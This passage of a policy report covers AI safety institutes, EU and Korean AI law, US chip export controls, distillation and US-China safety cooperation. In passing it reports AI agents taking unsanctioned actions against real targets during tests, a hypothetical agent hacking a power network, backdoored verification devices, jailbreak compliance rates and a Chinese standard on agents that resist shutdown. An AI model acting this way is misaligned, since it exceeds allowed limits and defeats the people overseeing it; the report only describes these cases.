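Most governments can't afford a tester as large as AISI, so they benefit from sharing methods. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "Safety" from their names. The network's new name describes a narrower purpose, which is to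 agree on how to measure what AI systems do and let each government decide how much risk to accept.

That narrower purpose probably helped keep the United States in the group after its government turned against international AI regulation. It also means the network gives no member a right to test a US company's model or to see another member's results. Joint tests have mostly been for working out how to test. In July 2025, for example, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on good practice.

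Members have received more direct help from agreements between two countries. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share access to models and exchange staff, and later that year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. AISI agreed with Australia's new institute in May 2026 to share research findings, and the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June.

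China was not among the network's founders. In February 2025 a group of Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, mainly to represent China in discussions abroad. The Chinese government prefers United Nations bodies, where every state has a seat, to groups that Western countries organise. The network's members can still examine Chinese models whose weights are public, as the test of Kimi K3 shows. Such tests cannot replace Chinese participation, because they do not cover models that Chinese companies have not released. OpenAI has nevertheless suggested building a global body out of the institutes.

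### The EU's code and the powers behind it

A developer can refuse AISI, but it must comply with the European Commission to keep selling in Europe. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market wherever their developers are based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach that level, so the Commission may hear about a model while it is still in training.

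The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains one way to meet the Act's broadly worded duties. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that do not sign have to prove compliance in some other way, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

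Under the safety chapter, a developer has to send the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each new model's risks and safeguards. It also has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. The deadline for first reporting a serious incident ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, which signed the code, took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If the portal had been European, the five-day limit would arguably have applied, although lawyers could dispute whether that limit covers an internal agent without a public model's usual safeguards.

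Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025, though Google warned that the EU's rules could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

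Meta and xAI still have to obey the Act, so their refusal is a weaker protest than it looks. The dispute is less about safety than the public argument suggested, since xAI accepted the chapter with the heaviest safety duties but rejected the one on copyright, which affects what data a company can train on.

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents and information, though the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company first. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants and set a deadline. If the answer is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can ultimately order a company to restrict a model or withdraw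 it from the market.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than the $1 million per violation that California can impose. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading information, so the company's first reply matters even if the Commission never opens a formal case. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

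The Act does not require the Commission to publish its requests, and it protects trade secrets in the replies. Outsiders may therefore learn of a request only if the company or the Commission discloses it. If neither discloses anything, that does not show that the developer has satisfied the AI Office. A developer that wants credit for cooperating could publish the date and subject of each request and the date it replied.

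### South Korea's act and the UK's plans

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to activity abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The government set the threshold for these models at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Foreign companies above a certain size, such as a million daily users in Korea, must appoint a representative there. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines. For a US developer, the requirement to appoint a representative probably matters more than the fine, because it gives Korean officials a named person to contact after an incident.

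The UK also plans to make some reporting compulsory. On 12 October Narayan announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The government has not settled the details. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said the effect will depend on which organisations the law covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident".

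### Objections to foreign testing and rules

Developers worry that each additional tester increases the risk that a model or details of its weaknesses will leak. They can manage the risk to the model itself by letting testers use it through an interface without holding the weights, as OpenAI did for its private testers. Reports of weaknesses are harder to protect, because a method for defeating safeguards can be sent in an email.

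AISI's July test revealed a more serious danger, that the test itself can cause harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. Developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic found three in a review of more than 141,000 cyber test runs, all in environments that outside contractors had provided. Since developers' tests carry this risk too, it is a good reason to set security standards for every tester, not to exclude foreign governments in particular.

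A company that gets similar questions in different formats from officials in London, Brussels and Seoul can fairly complain about duplication. Joint tests and shared methods reduce the extra work. Some repetition is worthwhile, though, because a second team may use a different method or find what the first missed. The most wasteful duplication is in paperwork, and governments could remove much of it by accepting one risk report in a common format.

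Institutes may also go easy on companies they depend on for access. AISI has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and a developer that dislikes its findings can decline the next test. The evidence from 2026 is fairly reassuring. AISI published an unflattering result about Astra and disclosed its own failure in July. Anthropic, whose model was responsible for almost all the unsanctioned actions, publicly thanked it. But these are only a few cases, and outsiders cannot know how many findings a tester softened or left out. The Commission faces less of this pressure because it can compel access, although it still needs specialists who can use that access.

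Pressure from Washington is the hardest objection for a US developer to deal with alone. A presidential memorandum of February 2025 threatened tariffs in response to foreign rules and fines that the administration considered unfair to US technology companies. Muncaster writes that the Trump administration had blocked foreign testing bodies from frontier models, and that AISI has since resumed its tests, including a test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He gives no source for the block, and AISI attributes the pause in its cyber tests to an incident of its own. AISI had also tested Astra by early September, so any block was temporary or incomplete. Muncaster may be referring to the June directive, which barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

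If such a ban returned, a US company could face a European demand for access that US law forbade it to meet. It would have to keep the model off the EU market or persuade one of the two governments to change its position. Political disapproval in Washington, without a legal ban, does not excuse a company from European law or prevent it from agreeing to a voluntary test in London. A developer that cites US pressure when refusing a foreign institute should therefore be able to identify the order that forbids the test.

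## Deciding whether to support chip export controls

The export powers used to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026 are better known as a way to keep advanced chips out of China. Developers lobby over chip controls, and their opinion matters because they know how much compute a frontier model needs. A developer that says it supports chip controls could mean blocking sales of older chips, stopping smuggling, restricting the rental of foreign data centres, or keeping chipmaking tools from Chinese factories. It can favour some of these policies and oppose others.

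### What the controls restrict

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the export controls of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them.

The controls cover chips whose performance exceeds certain limits. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's calculation speed with the bit length of the numbers it handles. Sending a chip above the limit to China, or to a Chinese-owned company elsewhere, requires a licence from BIS. Where the rules set a "presumption of denial", BIS normally refuses. Under case-by-case review, BIS and other agencies assess each application, and BIS may approve it with conditions.

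In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut for the US government. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, but companies can still train large models on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. For customers in China, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips whose total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and whose memory bandwidth is below a set limit. The H200, with a TPP of about 16,000, and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

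The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them. Its total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. The Chinese buyer must screen who uses the chips remotely, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that selling the H200 under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

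### Why few H200s reached China

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales to approved Chinese customers |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review |
| February | Nvidia has a licence for small amounts but no revenue from it |
| May | About ten Chinese companies have US permission to buy; Nvidia has delivered nothing |
| July | Kessler tells Congress that shipments have begun but are very few |
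| August | China lets in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent |
| Early November | About 600,000 H200s wait in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval |
| 17 November | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed H200s to China |

Beijing caused much of this delay. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says that Chinese buyers held back in May after guidance from their government. Officials wanted companies to use domestic chips, and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because H200s have to pass through US territory for Washington to collect its 25%. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when the first chips arrived in August, each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

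Washington had been fairly generous by comparison. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports licensing data that a House committee released on 19 November. Between December and May, BIS approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship, or about 26%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips went to firms that the Pentagon links to China's military. Four such firms received approval for 272,000 chips, but Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that three of them were not formally on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales. The fourth, Tencent, was on the list, and its 150,000 chips made up 17% of all the chips approved.

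The size of the Hong Kong stockpile is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the figure of 600,000 chips to two unnamed people. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. If those sales covered the whole stockpile, each chip would have sold for $4,000, far below the normal price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

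During 2026, Beijing probably limited legal H200 imports more than Washington did. A US developer that lobbied against the licences was trying to stop sales of chips that China's government mostly kept out. The licences could still matter if Beijing allowed more imports, because chips already in Hong Kong have passed the main American check, since US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

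### Smuggling, rented compute and chipmaking tools

Licensed sales are only one way for Chinese companies to get compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May that compares two possible futures for US-China competition, lists the other routes. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, as The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reported. He said Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

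Smuggling is hard to stop because an approved buyer can resell a chip after the exporter has done everything the law requires. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its technology for tracking chips' locations. This would help investigators find missing chips, but a chip's location does not show who is using it.

A Chinese company can also rent compute without moving any chips. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted chips for their own data centres abroad, but they could still rent chips someone else had installed. BIS had previously advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models this way, on restricted US chips in Southeast Asia.

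The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the practice in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide significant compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant compute as 12 million TPP at one site or across linked sites. That is about 750 H200s, according to an estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Tencent's licences alone covered 200 times as many. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

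The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers chips more likely to be diverted than in most countries. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Finally, the rule makes it harder for Chinese firms to have factories abroad make the advanced chips they design.

The rule's first effects came quickly. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's B300 chips, and that Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers. This is better evidence than any forecast that the rule restricts compute, although Moonshot may find another supplier.

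The rule has two weak points. It exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a customer sees, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from model training. Its legal basis is also doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS then issued the rule without the act.

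China's third route is to make its own chips, but it needs foreign equipment to do so. It has no access to the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to close gaps in the export limits on an older generation of these machines and to restrict servicing. Allies would bear much of the cost. The Dutch company ASML, for example, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

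Congress may soon write more of these controls into law. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip licences for countries such as China, and the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track their advanced chips. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. None was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

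### The safety argument for controls

A developer that supports controls on safety grounds relies on four premises:

1. Compute limits how capable a country's AI models can be.
2. Export controls limit China's compute.
3. A longer US lead gives US developers and their government more time for caution.
4. They will use that time for caution.

If any of them is false, the safety argument fails, though other arguments for controls may survive.

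The evidence for the first premise is good. Anthropic says that model capability has risen with compute for more than a decade, and that most of the gains came from using more compute. Executives at leading Chinese companies say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints. One said the effect of supplying restricted US chips to China would be "huge, really huge". These executives want to buy US chips, so they have some reason to exaggerate, but they are also contradicting their own government, whose officials and media call the controls futile.

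The obvious objection to export controls is that Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier with much less compute by finding better methods. Anthropic replies that researchers discover methods by running experiments, which require compute, so the country with more chips should discover more. But that doesn't explain why a country with fewer chips couldn't copy those methods once they became known.

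### An 11-fold gap and a lag of a few months

For the second premise, Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans. It estimated that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. If Nvidia's output tripled, for example, Huawei's could increase by half and still fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and, on the American side, Google's and Amazon's chips.

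Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that the United States would have access to roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. This forecast doesn't measure the present gap.

Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows fivefold a year in both countries and that capability depends only on that compute. A country with one-eleventh of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in ln 11 ÷ ln 5 = 2.40 ÷ 1.61 years, or about 18 months. Anthropic thinks that closing the gaps in the controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and the 18 months in this example is in the middle of that range.

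Measured lags are much shorter. Anthropic puts the US lead at "at least several months", and most outside measurements of Chinese and open-weight models show a lag of about four to seven months. On the same assumptions, a four-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of only 1.7 times, and a seven-month lag to 2.6 times.

Part of the difference is that Chinese companies can still smuggle and rent chips, whereas the 11-fold forecast assumes tighter controls. National totals are also a poor guide to the compute used to train one model. Several US companies compete at the frontier and use many of their chips to serve customers, while a Chinese company with fewer chips can concentrate them on a single training run.

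Followers also benefit from other people's research. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, and both countries learn them as soon as they are discovered. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and the lag shrinks to ln 11 ÷ ln 15 years, or about 11 months. Distillation can shorten the lag further, because a company that trains on a stronger model's answers skips some of the work of producing good training data.

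The measurements may also understate the lead. Most compare public releases, so they leave out finished models that US companies are still holding back, such as the three in METR's November findings.

The short lag is therefore compatible with compute mattering a great deal, but it shows that large differences in compute have not yet produced large differences in capability. Anthropic attributes this to evasion and distillation. If Anthropic is right, the lag should grow as long as the November rule holds and companies get better at blocking distillation. If Chinese models are still only four to seven months behind at the end of 2027, its case for controls will be considerably weaker.

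### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Critics of the second premise say that controls reduce China's compute now but increase it later. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who say much the same. Nvidia and Beijing have obvious reasons to make this argument, but a similar warning comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread and has no such obvious reason. He warns that controls may speed up China's development of high-end chips and lead suppliers to reorganise in ways that protect them from future controls.

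Anthropic answers that Beijing began its main chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls. Chinese factories also cannot yet make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. If production is the bottleneck, extra demand for Huawei's chips will not quickly increase its output.

Washington offered China the H200, a fairly good American chip, and Beijing still restricted imports to favour domestic suppliers. This supports Anthropic's side insofar as selling chips does not keep a country dependent if its government refuses to let them in. But the episode also fits Ding's view, since three years of controls had given Beijing good reason not to rely on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

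Much of this disagreement is about timing. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so a Chinese chip industry that catches up in the 2030s matters less to it. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding replies that people in AI governance have been telling him since 2017 that transformative AI is two years away. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar prediction, that it would arrive in 2026 or 2027.

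Ding also thinks that countries will take far longer to adopt AI than to invent it. His research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that adoption was slow each time, and electricity took decades to transform armed forces. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a military to put new AI capabilities into use within weeks. Ding concedes that AI systems that improve themselves could shorten the delay. He gives this possibility little attention, but it has become harder to dismiss because the developers have since reported automated research. A developer has good reason to accept the long-term drawbacks of controls if it expects transformative AI within three years, but not if it expects it in ten or more.

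### Who would use the extra time, and for what

Anthropic supports the third premise by arguing that if Chinese models are close behind, US companies will feel forced to release new models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. This is plausible, but most of the pressure on a US developer comes from other US developers, which the controls do not slow.

Ding is not convinced that a large US lead would be safer. He cites Armstrong and colleagues' theoretical model of a race in which each team knows only its own progress. In that model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capability is low and less dangerous when it is high. The model varies the number of teams, not the size of the lead, so it supports his doubt only indirectly. He also expects tighter controls to harm cooperation with China.

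Some evidence suggests that it matters who is ahead. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for US models. Chinese companies have also released many capable models with open weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. Delaying such models would give people time to prepare for misuse, even if no US company slowed down.

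But the fourth premise has the least support, since a company can improve the safeguards on its products without being willing to stop. In the better of the two futures Anthropic describes, US models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's in 2028 and the lead is still growing. The United States uses that lead to export AI, strengthen its cyber defences, deter rivals and set international norms, but no company slows down to make its systems safer.

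What Anthropic and the US government did in 2026 is little more reassuring. Anthropic, then one of the leading companies, dropped its promise to pause, and President Trump, whose government would have to impose any general slowdown, has rejected new rules.

Supporters can reply that a lead at least keeps caution possible, since a later government might want to slow down and could not do so safely if China had caught up. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the option open, but it is a weaker claim than saying controls will make AI development safer.

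Anthropic also makes an argument that doesn't depend on caution. It fears that China's government would use leading AI systems for repression, military advantage and hacking. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the state would have had first use of it. Ding thinks this is partly valid, because Chinese regulations on reporting software flaws might require a company to inform the government, though he says it is unclear who is covered by the regulations. He is more sceptical that China's progress in AI would entrench authoritarian rule elsewhere, and compares the claim to the earlier belief that the internet would spread democracy. A developer whose main concern is Chinese power should say so, and not present its position purely as a safety policy.

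### The dispute over distillation

Tighter chip controls would achieve less if Chinese companies could keep training their models on answers from US models. Anthropic accuses them of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers and calls the practice a "distillation attack". OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum have also condemned it.

Anthropic wants Congress to state in law that such attacks are illegal and to make it easier for developers to share evidence with each other and the government. By May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Anthropic says chip controls would also help, because a company still needs a fair amount of compute to train on the answers it has collected.

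The harder question is how broad a law should be. Developers often use distillation legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models. Ding cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that Anthropic's broad language could lead to rules that hurt AI development in the United States. He also questions whether Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's consistency, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless.

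Nobody outside the companies can easily check how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models, because the US developers hold the account records and the Chinese developers know what they trained on. A law against fake accounts and organised evasion of access limits would address the conduct Anthropic describes. A ban on learning from a competitor's outputs would go much further and also protect the current leaders from American start-ups.

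### What companies have asked for and what they gain

| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026: stop smuggling, close the foreign data-centre and equipment gaps, fund enforcement, outlaw distillation attacks, promote exports of US AI | Chinese competitors get less compute and fewer foreign customers |
| OpenAI | June 2026: strengthen controls, close known loopholes, invest in US compute and energy | The same, and possible public support for infrastructure it needs |
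| Nvidia | Until late 2026: opposed tighter controls and sought more sales to China. Since 30 November: open to supporting some limits | Chinese sales, and good relations with Congress |

Anthropic had already opposed the H200 decision in January, when Amodei criticised it at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The company's May paper is much more specific than its rivals' statements. Each request in the paper identifies a gap, so an outsider can later check whether the government closed it and whether Anthropic kept asking.

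OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) covers chip controls in part of one paragraph and mentions loopholes without specifying them. It calls leadership in advanced compute "a frontier safety strategy" but does not explain how the lead would make anyone more careful. Elsewhere it proposes requiring CAISI to test the most capable models before their release. This testing would use some of the time gained from the lead, although CAISI could not block a release.

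Nvidia has the most at stake. Huang has said China's market for AI chips could reach about $50 billion, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reported in February. In 2025 Nvidia helped defeat the Gain AI Act, which would have given US buyers first claim on its chips. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it.

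The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* called Nvidia's new openness to limits a notable shift. It came when the company had little to lose, since Congress was investigating it over smuggling and Beijing was already turning its chips away. The investment bank Jefferies thought the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. But Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If she is right, the controls are reducing Nvidia's future growth more than its current sales. Nvidia's position on limits could change again when supply catches up with demand.

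The interests of Google, Microsoft and Meta are clearer than their positions on export controls. Google makes both AI chips and frontier models, so controls can limit its chip sales while holding back its Chinese competitors. Microsoft and Meta buy very large numbers of chips and benefit if fewer go to China. Any US cloud company with data centres in Malaysia or Singapore also gains from the exemption in the November rule, because its local competitors now need a licence for the same chips. When one of these companies takes a position, it helps to check which of its businesses would benefit.

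### Choosing a position

A developer can decide whether to support each export control separately. The case is strongest for enforcing existing rules and tracking where chips go, because reducing smuggling is useful whether transformative AI arrives in two years or twenty.

Limits on rented compute probably have the largest short-term effect, if Chinese companies do train their best models abroad. But they also burden other countries, and the present rule may not survive a legal challenge. A developer that wants the limits to last should support legislation that gives BIS clear authority to impose them. Controls on chipmaking equipment are the best answer to worries about Chinese self-reliance because they directly slow China's chip production, but they depend on cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan. A developer with offices and customers in those countries could explain to their governments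 why it supports the controls, so that the pressure doesn't come only from the US government.

Opposing every sale of older chips is harder to justify on safety grounds. The benefit of blocking these sales depends on advanced AI arriving soon and on Beijing wanting the chips, which it mostly refused in 2026. A developer could reasonably ask for a lower cap on the number of chips sold and better screening of buyers instead of a complete ban.

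Whichever controls it supports, a developer can make its safety argument more credible by saying in advance what it would do with a longer lead. It might promise to use a stated share of its compute for safety research once US models are a year ahead, or to support a legal limit on automated AI research, including its own.

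## Safety talks and agreements that include China

A developer that supports chip controls may still want to cooperate with China on safety. Some forms of cooperation require only that researchers meet, while the most demanding would have US and Chinese inspectors enter each other's data centres. The table orders five options by how much they demand.

| Option | What a company can do itself | What needs a state | Progress by early December 2026 |
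|---|---|---|---|
| Expert exchange | Meet Chinese researchers; publish safety research | Visas and clear export rules | A Beijing group visited OpenAI in October |
| Shared test methods | Publish how it tests models | Decisions about which tests involve state secrets | The US expected an exchange in November; no public sign of one |
| Incident channel between governments | Detect incidents and report them quickly | Officials at both ends and an agreed definition of an incident | Agreed in September; status unclear |
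| Agreed guidelines | Adopt the same thresholds as its competitors | A joint text and laws to apply it | The US says both leaders want humans involved in military decisions |
| Verified limits | Build and test inspection equipment | Access for inspectors and a response to cheating | Washington and Beijing have both resisted a slowdown |

A company can begin expert exchanges and work on test methods without waiting for a government, but it will need legal advice. The deemed-export rule behind the June directive can also apply to technology that a company shows a Chinese visitor in California. US export rules generally don't cover information that is already public, so publishing a test method is safer than sharing it privately.

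An incident channel has to connect the two governments because a company can't speak for its government. If a US company's AI agent broke into the network of a Chinese power company, the developer could describe the flaw and hand over its logs. But Beijing would also want to know whether US intelligence ordered the attack, and it would have little reason to believe an American company's answer. The researcher Christopher LaRoche made a similar point in November, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A call between officials wouldn't prove good faith either, but each side could ask questions before retaliating.

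Guidelines and verified limits depend even more on states. Companies can copy each other's safety thresholds, but only governments can hold every developer to them. The draft treaties and *AI 2040*'s Plan A are among the proposals that depend most on states.

### Safety knowledge a developer can share

Some safety research also helps a rival build stronger models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's ratings to train a model to give answers they prefer, which makes the model both safer and more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for safety topics on which countries such as the United States and China could work together at acceptable risk.

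"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" considers four dangers of joint safety work between rivals such as the United States and China. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than the leader. It could also expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to plant something harmful. The paper judges verification research and shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations.

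Verification research usually looks for ways to check a claim that one side has already made, so it reveals little about how to build a model. For example, a method for proving how much compute a training run used doesn't help anyone train a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

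Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security, and checks built into chips may require detailed knowledge of the hardware. A partner could also hide a backdoor in a jointly designed device so that it reports compliance even when its owner cheats. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. That should work well for software, but users of a physical device would also have to trust the factory that made it.

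Protocols are written procedures, such as safety frameworks, definitions of an incident and standards for protecting model weights. They are low-risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. A rival may therefore learn very little from them, although a shared definition can still save time in an emergency. States and companies sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own products.

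Infrastructure is riskier because the same computers and software can support both safety research and dangerous development. Evaluations can expose national security information, particularly when they test whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon.

The paper does not measure the benefits of cooperation, so a low-risk topic isn't necessarily useful. The paper's criteria can still help a developer decide what to share, as in these examples.

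| Material | Share with a Chinese developer or institute? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident and a template for reporting it | Yes | Contains no technical secrets |
| Method for proving how much compute a run used | Yes, preferably by publishing it | Does not help train a better model |
| Rules for keeping test agents away from real systems | Yes | Prevents accidents that could reach either country |
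| Test questions about pathogens or weapons | No | The questions may reveal sensitive knowledge |
| Working methods for defeating the company's safeguards | No, at least until it has fixed them | A leak would help attackers |
| Training methods that make models both safer and more capable | Not without weighing the capability gain | May help the other side catch up |

Rules for testing agents may be the best place to start talks with China. In 2026, agents acted against real targets during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI, so all three have learned something about isolating a test environment. Their advice could help a Chinese developer avoid the same mistake, which would make networks outside China safer too, and it would do little to improve the developer's models.

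### Safety practice among Chinese developers

Chinese developers have made safety promises but publish little evidence of how they keep them. DeepSeek and others signed domestic commitments that came from a think tank under China's industry ministry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the absence of most Chinese companies from the Seoul commitments "a substantial limitation", and the few that signed do not appear on METR's list of published frameworks. By Anthropic's count, most leading Chinese developers had published no safety test results by 2025.

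Outsiders can gather their own evidence about many of the best Chinese models, because these models have open weights and anyone can test them. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched the second version of its risk-monitoring platform in July 2026. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold by August and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. A September issue reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had a staged release. This suggests that a developer of open models can be more careful about when it gives everyone access.

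Open weights also make an agreement harder to reach. The Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese models. If two countries agreed to limit a dangerous capability, neither could recall a model that people had already downloaded. Such an agreement would also require Beijing to restrict releases that bring it influence abroad. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's view of open releases.

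The Chinese government's approach to AI safety overlaps with the Western one but has an additional purpose. In November, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the US think tank New America, wrote in the newspaper *Al Bayan* about a September Chinese report on frontier AI risks. The report, which is linked to China's internet regulator, covers attacks on power supplies and hospitals as well as catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and calls for testing before deployment. A new framework from China's main standards body addresses AI agents that resist shutdown.

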